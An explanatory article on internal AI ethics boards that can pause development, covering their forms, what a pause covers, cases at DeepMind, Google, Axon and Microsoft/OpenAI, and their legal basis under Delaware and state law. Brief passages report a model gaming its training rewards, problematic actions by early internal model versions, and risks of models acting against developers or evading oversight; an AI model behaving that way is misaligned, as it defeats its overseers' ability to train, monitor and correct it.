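# Internal ethics boards with power to pause AI development: their design, legal basis and record

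## What is an internal ethics board, and what can it pause?

An ethics board is a group set up to promote a company's ethical conduct. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have created such boards since the 2010s. Some boards only advise, some approve or refuse particular projects, and a few elect the people who direct the company. A board is internal if the company or its founders made it part of the company's structure. This excludes regulators, courts and governments, even where they can stop the same work. Pause power is the authority to stop or delay AI work, directly or by controlling those who can.

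This model began in medicine, where researchers need approval from an institutional review board before they experiment on people. Each board is a committee with at least one member from outside the institution. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, Jordan (2019) counted 11,913 such boards on the US government's register and noted that researchers who skip them risk a charge of misconduct. Jordan proposed a similar committee for AI, but left open as a design question whether it should be able to stop research, as medical boards can.

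AI companies seem to have set up ethics committees more readily than they have given them the power to pause work. *What is an AI ethics board?* (2018), a guide by the law firm CMS, suggests duties that include writing policies, training staff, handling complaints and examining research proposals. It also suggests that the board make decisions about how the company uses or researches AI. That could include stopping work, but the guide doesn't say so explicitly.

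### Who runs a company

What an ethics board can stop depends on its position relative to the people who run the company. The board of directors legally directs a company and appoints and removes its chief executive. The chief executive and the other senior managers, together called "management", run the business from day to day. An ethics board is a different body from the board of directors, although the same people sometimes sit on both.

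Shareholders own the company, but day-to-day authority belongs to the directors alone, according to a law casebook on H2O, a platform for open textbooks. Shareholders elect directors, can dismiss them in some circumstances, and vote on a few large matters such as mergers. They generally cannot order the company to withhold a model they think is dangerous, but with enough votes they can elect directors who will withhold it.

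Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors or trustees to act loyally and carefully for the company, purpose or people they serve. Delaware law governs both Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. Directors who hold back a profitable model need a reason that fits the duty, though Delaware courts defer to business judgments made loyally and carefully.

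A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. This form gives directors more room to put safety ahead of revenue, but it does not require them to do so. Under the Delaware Code, a company's stated public benefit does not give its directors a duty to members of the public.

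### Five forms of ethics board

An advisory council is the weakest form of internal ethics board. The business school IMD describes it as a sounding board, usually made up mostly of outside advisers whom the company picks for their expertise. Management can consult the council, ignore its advice or close it.

A management committee consists of senior employees. CMS described Microsoft's Aether committee in 2018 as drawing senior leaders from engineering, research, consulting and the legal department. Such employees can often stop a project because its staff report to them. But their authority comes from the chief executive, who can overrule them.

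A committee of the board of directors sits above management. Its members are directors, and the full board can delegate almost all of its authority to them, as another H2O casebook passage explains. If the delegation is wide enough, the committee can make a decision to halt a release that binds the chief executive, without first going back to the full board.

The remaining two forms work from outside the company's board, by choosing who sits on it. In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for other people. That property can include shares with a special right to elect directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which has no financial stake in the company, uses such shares to elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. A nonprofit parent is a charity or similar organisation that controls a for-profit company. The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI's for-profit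 company, and a committee of the foundation's own board, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), can require safeguards or halt releases. OpenAI's arrangement combines a nonprofit parent with a board committee, so the forms are better understood as parts that a company can combine.

Distance from management makes a board harder to dissolve but can leave it less informed. A chief executive can quickly dissolve an advisory council but not a trust. But a management committee hears about worrying test results informally, while trustees usually depend on somebody choosing to tell them.

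### What can be paused

"Pausing AI" can mean at least five different things, and a body with power over one may have none over the others.

The earliest point at which a board can intervene is before a research project begins. A committee modelled on medical ethics committees reviews the plan and can refuse approval before work starts, when there is no system to shut down.

The next stage is training, which builds a model by adjusting its weights, an enormous set of numbers, until it performs well. A training pause is a decision to stop building or further training a model, whether or not the company meant to release it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a recent pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training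 rewards its successes. At the time of the August announcement, OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. One reason was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. "Critical" is a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a stop.

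A training pause can cover only part of the work, or involve undoing some of it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused only the higher-risk practice environments in its reinforcement learning, for several weeks, while it built a monitor for them. Months earlier, it had discarded three days of training on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, after the model began to game its rewards, and restarted from a copy saved before that behavior began. In April, it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. A board told that a company has "paused training" ought to ask what the company stopped, because the phrase can mean anything from a complete stop to a freeze on changes to training environments.

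A company can also pause internal use of a model, which often begins long before customers get access. After a security incident involving its models and the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research computing clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then let each workload resume once it met new security requirements.

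A release halt is a decision to withhold a finished model from users, temporarily or permanently. In its 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave a small number of partners access for defensive work. Anthropic said that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required the decision.

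Withdrawing a product already on sale is harder on customers, who may have built their work around it. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. Its official reason was declining traffic, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. Outside pressure can also lead a company to withdraw a model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and shut it off within days, along with the related Mythos 5, after a White House directive barred foreign nationals from using either model. Every customer lost access because, as The Next Web (2026) reported, Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from domestic ones in real time. Anthropic's other models kept running.

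### Why a halt at release leaves the model in use

A release halt is the one of the five that people tend to picture, but it stops less than it appears to. The company still has the weights on its computers, so employees can keep using the model, and the company can keep improving it unless somebody also pauses training.

Mythos Preview shows the gap. For the first time, Anthropic arranged a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version of a model widely. It opened the model to them on February 24, 2026. The system card announcing the decision against general release came out in April, when the model had been in use inside the company for over a month. The card also describes problematic actions by early internal versions. Staff reported that the model made them four times as productive on average, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *What Should Frontier AI Developers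 Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026).

The version that staff use may also be less restrained. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often run "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions no customer would get, such as access to private code or the ability to launch training runs. Companies accept weaker safeguards in return for better performance because they know their employees and mostly don't know their customers. Outsiders see little of this, since internal models don't generate the complaints, press coverage and independent research that released models do, and the public has to rely on what the company chooses to publish.

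*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, identifies three risks that testing before release does little to address: thieves may steal the weights, insiders may misuse the model, and the model may act against its developer's intentions during training or internal use. A footnote adds that taking a model off the market ends the risk of misuse by customers, and stopping internal use ends the risk from that use, but stopping training leaves the risk of theft because the weights still exist. For a body with pause power, pausing a training run early is therefore more useful than pausing it late, and the weights need good security during a pause of any length.

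Release halts are still useful. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, including large-scale misuse by outsiders, and calls it probably necessary. But it is a mistake to treat an unreleased model as harmless. Kwon and Casper add that internal use contributes to later releases, because a company that withholds a model from the public but lets it design experiments and write code is using it to build the next one. A board that can halt only releases might hold back one model without stopping the company from using it to develop its successor sooner.

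### How strong is the power?

Pause powers also differ in strength. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, by how far the body can change the outcome when management disagrees.

| Power | What the body can do | What can still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Receive plans, dates and test results | Nobody has to respond |
| To advise | Give an opinion before the decision | Management can listen and carry on |
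| To request a delay | Ask for more time | Management can refuse |
| To veto | Withhold a consent that the company needs | The work may never reach the point of consent, or reach it too late for scrutiny |
| To order a stop | Halt work already under way | The body has to know about the work, and staff have to obey |
| To replace the people who decide | Elect or remove directors, who can remove the chief executive | It takes time, and new directors use their own judgment |

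A body with a veto can refuse only what management must bring to it for consent. If the rules require consent only for releases, the body can block a release but not a training run. An order to stop does not depend on a request for consent, and it need not come from a senior body. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The staff on call can act faster than a committee of directors could, but they cannot change the company's plans for the coming year.

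Two hypothetical cases challenge the ranking. Suppose a company gives a council of outside experts a binding veto over every release, and tells them about each model at noon on the day before launch. The council ranks fourth of six, but its members have one evening to read a report that may be as long as the Mythos Preview system card, which runs past 240 pages. They can consent to or veto something they have not understood. A veto would hold, but it would really be a demand for more reading time, made when delay costs the company most. Few councils could do that at every launch and keep management's goodwill. If the rules also count silence as consent, the council has little more than a right to be informed.

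A short deadline does not necessarily make a review ineffective. Anthropic's review before internal use also lasted 24 hours, but the company had planned it around a fairly narrow question, whether the model might damage internal systems. The hypothetical council would have to decide the whole question of release without preparation. Even if it vetoed release for good reasons, the company's staff would continue to use the model.

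Now suppose a trust cannot veto, approve or order anything, but can replace a majority of the directors whenever it likes. It could not stop a launch planned for tomorrow. The trustees would first have to agree among themselves and find and appoint new directors, and the new board would then have to instruct the chief executive or dismiss him. The new directors might also look at the evidence and decide to launch, since their fiduciary duty does not require them to obey the trustees. Over a year, however, the trust would have more influence than the council. The directors know who can remove them, so a private request from the trustees may be enough to win a delay that the council would have had to fight for. The trust's influence also extends to training runs and internal use, which the council's veto does not cover.

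The ranking still measures what a body can eventually bring about, but it is a poor guide to what the body can do right away. How early the body learns of the work matters about as much as its formal power. With three months' notice, the council could seriously obstruct a dangerous release, while a trust that learns of launches only after they are announced can only punish the directors afterwards.

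## What could the ethics boards at Google, DeepMind, Axon and Microsoft stop?

Google, its subsidiary DeepMind, the police-equipment company Axon and Microsoft all had ethics boards of some kind before 2022. Most of these boards could only advise. The main exception was a board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI, which was responsible for clearing new models before release. Microsoft reportedly tested GPT-4 on the public without that board's clearance.

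### DeepMind's ethics board and internal councils

Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014, but for years outsiders could learn almost nothing about it. The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies for details and got one on-the-record answer, in January 2016. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive at the time, said that DeepMind had convened the board, that it was "progressing very well", and that its discussions were confidential because it was an internal board.

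A *Book review* on the online forum LessWrong quotes Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Hassabis, on an early meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. According to Mallaby, they then used what they had heard to "double-cross" Hassabis when OpenAI started up as a rival. It is unclear whether this safety board was the ethics board that Google had promised, but there seems to be no public record of it stopping a project.

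DeepMind's founders also tried and failed to get something stronger than a board. They wanted a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). Lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to let DeepMind go, and Hoffman pledged $1 billion to help it become independent, according to Mallaby's account in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over, and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. A separate legal structure might have let DeepMind refuse Google, but under this arrangement Google's executives would judge work that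 Google owned and hoped to profit from.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, a page on the company's website, describes two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council checks research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams behind them. It can recommend that a project stop or continue only under certain conditions. The page lists its co-chairs as Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Nothing DeepMind has published seems to give either council a veto.

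The power to refuse a release apparently belongs to a different body. Google (2026) writes in its report on responsible AI that DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". It can presumably refuse them too, though Google doesn't appear to have published a case in which the forum did. The same report describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Together, these people could stop almost anything Google does, but as a council they only give the board and management what Google calls "perspectives and recommendations".

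Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is fairly precise about what needs a decision but vague about who makes it. Google tests a new frontier model against its capability thresholds before the first full release outside the company. If the model has reached a threshold, staff develop safeguards and assess how much risk remains. The release can then go ahead only after "the appropriate governance function" finds that risk acceptable. The framework's section on governance doesn't name a body, so this could be the Launch Review forum, one of the councils or somebody else. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls that section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on Google's internal judgment.

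High-risk internal use needs the same approval if the model could greatly speed up AI research or might be able to evade human oversight. Further training does not need that approval, and the only condition on it is security. Google is supposed to protect the model's weights to a recommended level before developing the model further, but it may decide that its existing protection is adequate. Google's rules therefore provide for halting a release, and sometimes internal use, but hardly at all for pausing training. Even halting a release becomes harder to justify once a competitor has released a similar model with weak safeguards, because the framework lets Google treat that as a reason to think its own release would add little risk.

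Google has also been reorganising the people who do this work. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Later that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs organisation, which brings it closer to the company's lobbying. Some people inside the company worried that the team would lose independence and get worse at spotting risks in new models. Whether the Responsibility and Safety Council will also move is unclear. If this team was finding the problems that the council reviews, the council could become weaker even if its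 formal powers stay the same.

### Google's external council of 2019

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would advise it on the ethics of AI. It closed the council about a week later, before the members had met.

Critics objected to two members of Google's council. Kay Coles James ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and critics opposed her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company, which bothered people who already opposed Google's work for the military. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against James's appointment, and another member withdrew. Google could have dropped James and angered conservatives, or kept her and probably lost more members. Instead, it ended the council, saying it couldn't work as Google had wanted.

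The council never reviewed a product, so its closure is poor evidence about whether outside advice works. It does illustrate how little protection an advisory council has from the company that appoints it. Google had announced that the members would serve through 2019 and meet four times, but it did not need their consent to close the council early.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drones

Axon makes Tasers (electric-shock weapons) and body cameras for police. Its AI ethics board had about a dozen members, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. The board is the best-documented test of an advisory board, because its members voted on a product and most later published their reasons. The members knew they had no power to stop Axon from doing anything, but Axon had promised to consult them before it made major decisions or announcements of this kind.

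For several years the arrangement seemed to work. In 2019 Axon decided not to put face recognition in its body cameras after the board advised that the technology wasn't reliable enough. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members who left also claimed some credit for Axon's withdrawal of a software tool that collected social media data.

In 2021 Axon told its ethics board about ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year considering it, according to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), a report that nine former members wrote with the Policing Project at New York University. The board set aside uses such as crowd control and border patrol, and concentrated on the use it found most persuasive. An officer facing an armed person often can't get close enough to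 use an ordinary Taser, which has a range of 25 feet at most, and may shoot instead. A Taser on a drone might save that person's life.

The board then designed a trial with the strictest safeguards it could think of. The Taser would not fire until a supervisor confirmed that firing it was lawful and within policy. Local legislators would have to authorise the drones, and the public would be able to see video of each use. In May 2022 the members still voted eight to four against the trial.

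Both sides took the possible benefit seriously, since American police shoot and kill more than a thousand people a year. The four members in favour thought the safeguards were good enough to try the drones in a few cities. The other eight doubted that the safeguards would work in real police departments. The United States has about 18,000 departments, which vary widely in quality, and officers fired for misconduct often find work at another one. A successful trial would lead to wider sales, and Axon could not know every officer who ended up flying a drone.

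On May 24, before the board had explained its vote to the company, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it had "formally begun development" of a Taser drone to stop mass shootings, including in schools. In an Associated Press interview that appears in TRT World's *US company offers Taser-armed drones to stop school shootings*, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said he wanted to raise the idea while people were still open to it. He said that if he waited six months, people would forget the pain and think more about what could go wrong.

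Accounts differ on whether Axon consulted the board first. According to The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), members said that the announcement came without consultation. Smith said that he had discussed the possibility of such a product with them. The former members' report explains most of the disagreement. Axon consulted the board at length about drones for police officers. Drones in schools came up briefly, but Axon never asked the board to evaluate them and the board never did. Members heard about the announcement only in the week it was made. They begged the company to hold off, then issued a unanimous statement in which they called the decision "deeply regrettable". Axon posted the statement on Twitter. Axon seems to have informed the board about the school drones without consulting it, and to have gone ahead with something more ambitious than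 a plan the board had just rejected.

On Sunday, June 5, Axon said that it was pausing the project "in light of feedback". Board member Wael Abd-Almageed had earlier told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning, according to *Axon halts Taser drone work* (Dastin and Dave, 2022). (Published counts of the board's size range from eleven to thirteen; the members' own report and Fortune (2022) give twelve.) The vote, the pleading and the written protest hadn't prevented the announcement, and Axon paused the project only once the members were leaving. Axon was also facing plenty of outside criticism, so the resignations may not have been the whole reason, but the former members' report treats them as the cause, and the timing fits.

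The pause did not last. The members who forced it had done so by resigning, so they had no say in when it ended. The board disbanded, and by September 2023 Axon was telling The Markup that it had no such product for sale but was still exploring the idea in research and development. In July 2023 it had bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and ground robots. Axon also replaced the board with the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on "a limited number of products per year". An Axon executive vice-president leads the council, and The Markup found no public reports from it.

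Axon followed the board's advice on face recognition for longer, but eventually stopped following that too. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compare faces with a list of 6,341 people the police had already flagged, according to Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025). Barry Friedman, the law professor who had chaired the ethics board, told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Smith said the trial was "early-stage field research", not a product launch, the Daily Herald reported. Six years is a substantial delay for a board with no formal power, but Axon alone decided when to end it.

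A board at one company also can't bind another. The startup Campus Guardian Angel has drones that fire pepper balls at an attacker or ram him, and eight schools in Florida and Georgia plan to test them, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026). Axon's board considered its competitors before it voted. They might follow an Axon drone with ones that had fewer safeguards, but if Axon held back, it would lose the chance to set a high standard for everyone else. The members could not settle which was worse.

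### Microsoft's Aether committee and the board it shared with OpenAI

Microsoft's Aether committee advises the company's leaders on the challenges and opportunities of AI. Its senior members may be able to stop work in their own departments, but the committee's role is advisory, and outsiders can't easily tell how often the company's leaders take its advice.

The Deployment Safety Board had a stronger role on paper. In 2023, when the British government asked AI companies for their safety policies, Microsoft said that it and OpenAI had together defined capability thresholds. If a model reached one, their joint board would review it before its first release, or before either company built it into a further product. The review included trying to find out what the model could do. They set up the process in 2021, and Microsoft wrote that they had used it for several frontier models, including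 GPT-4.

By then, according to later reporting, Microsoft had already bypassed the board at least once. In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to the Indian newspaper Madhyamam's summary of the investigation (*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*), Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without their knowing that they were using an unreleased model. Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice and without the joint board's clearance.

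Windows Central reports that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. It also suggests that the episode may have contributed to the OpenAI board's decision to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The report doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's statement to the British government, because the review board could have assessed GPT-4 before its public launch in 2023 and still have missed the earlier test in India.

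If the report is right, Microsoft could bypass the board because it had a copy of the model and ran the search engine, so it could connect the two without asking. A company can also tell itself that a small test in one country isn't a release, even though users can't tell the difference. The board would have been harder to bypass if OpenAI had kept technical control of the model and refused to switch it on for Bing until the board agreed.

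It is unclear whether the joint board still exists. Microsoft's 2023 answer appears to be the last official description of it, and neither company seems to have announced its closure.

### Public resignations and private advice

Resigning in public was the strongest thing Axon's board could do to win a pause, but members can resign only once, and afterwards they are not there to object when the company starts again. They also need the public to notice and to know why they resigned. Axon's members had signed agreements not to disclose its future products, and they could write about ION only because Axon had already made it public. If Axon had developed the school drones in secret, they could have resigned but could hardly have told anyone why. At DeepMind, where the public did not know who was on the ethics board, a resignation might have gone unnoticed.

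The public record probably makes these boards' advice look weaker than it is. There is usually nothing to announce when a board talks managers out of a project, but somebody may resign or leak if managers ignore it. For example, Axon's board looked fairly successful until June 2022, and outsiders know about some of its successes mainly because members listed them when they left. DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council may have stopped or reshaped projects that nobody outside Google has heard of.

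But the Axon members also wrote that the company had rejected their advice before, and the advice it took may have been easy to follow. For example, Smith cited technical limitations as well as ethical concerns when he left out face recognition in 2019, so Axon might have waited anyway. Private influence also doesn't help outsiders decide how much to trust a company. Between 2014 and 2016, they couldn't tell whether DeepMind's ethics board was quietly changing decisions or had never met. Google could clear up some of this without revealing secrets by publishing how many projects its councils review each year and how many they recommend stopping.

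## Where does the legal power to stop a company's work come from?

Axon's ethics board could not enforce its vote because Axon had given it no legally binding power. An ethics board can bind a company only if its power has a legal source, and there are eight main candidates. The table shows how each works for a Delaware company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

| Source of power | Who creates it | Who can revoke it | Who can go to court if the company ignores it |
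|---|---|---|---|
| Provision in the corporate charter | The founders, or later the board and shareholders | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders |
| Delegation to a board committee | The board of directors | The board, unless the charter or bylaws protect the committee | Shareholders, usually on the company's behalf |
| Voting rights of a special share | The charter | The board and shareholders, usually with the holder's consent | The holder of the share |
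| Trust agreement | Whoever sets up the trust | Those whose consent the agreement or trust law requires | An "enforcer", against the trustees |
| Contract between parent and subsidiary | The two companies | The two companies | Either company |
| Nonprofit's charitable purpose | The nonprofit's founders | The nonprofit's board, under the attorney general's eye | The attorney general |
| Commitment to an attorney general | The company and the attorney general | Both together, or as the terms allow | The attorney general |
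| Statute | A legislature | The legislature, or Congress by overriding a state | The state's attorney general, under the AI laws passed so far |

None of these lets a member of the public sue because a company released a model that its ethics board wanted to hold back.

### Charters, committees and special shares

Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board of directors is in charge of a company unless the corporate code or the company's certificate of incorporation (the charter it files with the state) provides otherwise. The charter can transfer a power from the board to somebody else.

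A company could use this exception to create a very strong veto. Its charter might require the consent of a named panel of scientists before any model above a certain capability threshold goes to customers. Neither the chief executive nor the directors could overrule the panel, and removing the requirement would ordinarily take a board resolution and a shareholder vote. No leading AI developer appears to have given outside advisers a veto like this. That may be partly because it would be hard to undo if the panel turned out to be wrong, slow or controlled by people friendly to a rival.

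A board committee is much easier to set up because it only takes a board resolution. Section 141 bars committees from changing the bylaws (the company's internal rules) and from approving most matters that need a shareholder vote, but neither limit prevents a committee from halting a model. A committee can have a single member and can meet by phone, or act by email if every member agrees, so it could stop a launch in an afternoon.

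However, every member of the committee must be a director, so a panel of outside experts can only advise it. A board that created a committee by resolution can normally abolish it the same way, so the committee's survival depends on the other directors' support.

A special share works less directly. A charter can let one class of shares elect directors, and it can give some directors more votes than others. In principle, one director chosen for an interest in safety could outvote the rest of the board. But the holder of a special share, such as the LTBT's Class T share in Anthropic, can't use it to give orders about a model. The trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said in an Associated Press story on Boston 25 News.

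The special share also affects who can remove a director. Normally, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove directors with or without cause. But if one class of shares elected a director, only that class can remove the director without cause. Other shareholders who object to a halt may therefore be unable to vote out the director who ordered it.

### Trusts, contracts and charities

The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects them, but a trust that exists to make AI go well for humanity has no particular person who can do that. Delaware deals with this in section 3556 of its trust law, which Counsel Stack publishes in its current form. The section allows a "purpose trust", which can have any declared purpose that is possible to achieve, even if the purpose isn't charitable and the trust has no identifiable beneficiary.

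Instead of beneficiaries, a purpose trust can have an enforcer, a person with the right to take the trustees to court. The trust agreement can name one. If it doesn't, Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business and trust disputes, can appoint one. Unless the agreement says otherwise, anyone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint an enforcer, but "a general public interest" is not enough. It is unclear who would qualify when the purpose is to benefit everybody. The agreement can also give one person the exclusive right to sue, so the people who write it have a lot of control over whether anyone will ever hold the trustees to the trust's purpose.

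The enforcer also matters for revocation. Under the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2026), a purpose trust's purpose can change only by the routes that Delaware law sets out, one of which is modification by consent. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, which became law in August 2025 and also applies to older trusts, requires every serving enforcer to consent to such a modification or confirm in writing that they don't object, unless the trust agreement sets a different rule. A trust with no serving enforcer lacks this protection.

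Even a well-protected trust agreement binds only the trustees, so it doesn't oblige the company to stop anything. The trustees' power over the company comes from what the trust owns, usually shares, or from a separate contract with the company.

A contract can be more specific. A parent company could sign an agreement requiring its subsidiary to stop training a model within a day of receiving written notice. But the parties can also agree to drop the clause, and outsiders generally can't sue to enforce it. A parent and a subsidiary with mostly the same directors are also unlikely to sue each other.

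Delaware judges have also been wary of contracts that take decisions away from a board. In one case on the Delaware Courts website, a company had agreed to get its founder's approval before various major transactions. The judge held that this broke section 141 because the agreement was about governing the company, but added that a similar clause could well be valid in a commercial agreement. The legislature loosened the rule in 2024, so the case isn't a safe guide to what companies can sign now. Still, a clause in a technology licence that lets a model's owner switch it off looks more like an ordinary commercial term than a clause that gives an outsider a say over everything the company launches.

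The public doesn't know whether Microsoft's contract with OpenAI required it to get clearance from the board the two companies shared. If it did, OpenAI might have had a legal claim over the reported test of GPT-4 in India. If the clearance was only a shared procedure, OpenAI could do little more than complain.

A nonprofit's directors have a duty to pursue its charitable purpose, which gives them a good reason to stop something that endangers it. But the duty rarely determines what they should stop. Directors are probably doing their duty whether they release a model or hold it back, as long as they honestly believe their choice will benefit humanity. The attorney general enforces the duty. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of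 OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

An attorney general can also ask a company for promises. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, spent a year reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. In October 2025 she agreed not to object, on conditions that included giving the nonprofit's safety committee the power to halt releases. An attorney general can sue without owning shares and has a public duty to oversee charities, so a promise to one is harder to ignore than a promise to an advisory council. But Jennings had leverage because OpenAI wanted to restructure. An attorney general has much less leverage over a company that isn't asking for anything, and a successor may take less interest in promises already made.

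### California, New York and Illinois

California has made it unlawful for a large AI developer to break its own safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places this duty on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train frontier models, which the law defines by the computing power used in training. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they test for catastrophic risks, how they review the results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and what internal governance ensures that they follow these processes.

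California's SB 53 has given some internal ethics boards a kind of legal backing they didn't have before, provided the company wrote the board's role into its framework. Suppose a framework promises that a safety committee will approve every model above a capability threshold before release, and the chief executive releases one without asking. This would once have been a matter between the chief executive and the board of directors. Now the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is.

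The backing is fairly weak. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the penalty section doesn't provide for an order to take the model down. A California Legislature analysis shows that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing the bill. For the smallest company that the duty covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, which it might earn back in hours if the model is popular. The company would probably worry more about the embarrassment of a lawsuit than about the fine.

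A company can also change the framework before it acts, and then has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In the example, the chief executive could have had the company delete the committee's role on Monday, released the model on Tuesday and explained the change the following month. That would look terrible, but the release wouldn't break the amended framework.

SB 53 may even encourage vagueness, because a company that names a committee and says exactly when it must meet takes on more legal risk than one that doesn't. The law doesn't require a framework to include a halt at any particular level of risk, and a company whose framework includes no halt doesn't violate it by continuing. Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to "the appropriate governance function", so an attorney general would struggle to show that the wrong body had approved a release.

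Two other parts of SB 53 could help an ethics board find out about a problem. Large developers must let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with officers and directors at least every three months. The law also forbids companies from silencing these employees if they have reasonable cause to warn the attorney general or federal authorities. But it protects only employees, so it would not cover the outside members of an ethics board like Axon's, who had signed agreements not to disclose future products. Federal law overrides SB 53, as does a federal contract whose terms strictly conflict with it.

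New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and imposes the same duty to comply with a published framework, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and private individuals can't sue under it, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains. New York mainly adds a regulator. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers and can make rules, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Because the office will deal with these companies every year, it may notice that a safety committee has quietly stopped meeting, whereas an attorney general with a whole state's business to attend to probably wouldn't.

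Under Illinois's SB 315, large developers must hire an independent firm each year from 2028 to check whether they have complied with the law. New York's lawmakers dropped a similar requirement from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 315 has the same penalties as New York's law, and only Illinois's attorney general can enforce it, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

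Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the version that left its first chamber, the auditor can see unredacted documents. The auditor must report material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. If management had overruled a committee whose approval the framework required, the auditor would have good reason to include that in the report, whereas outsiders have mostly learned of such decisions from leaks and resignations.

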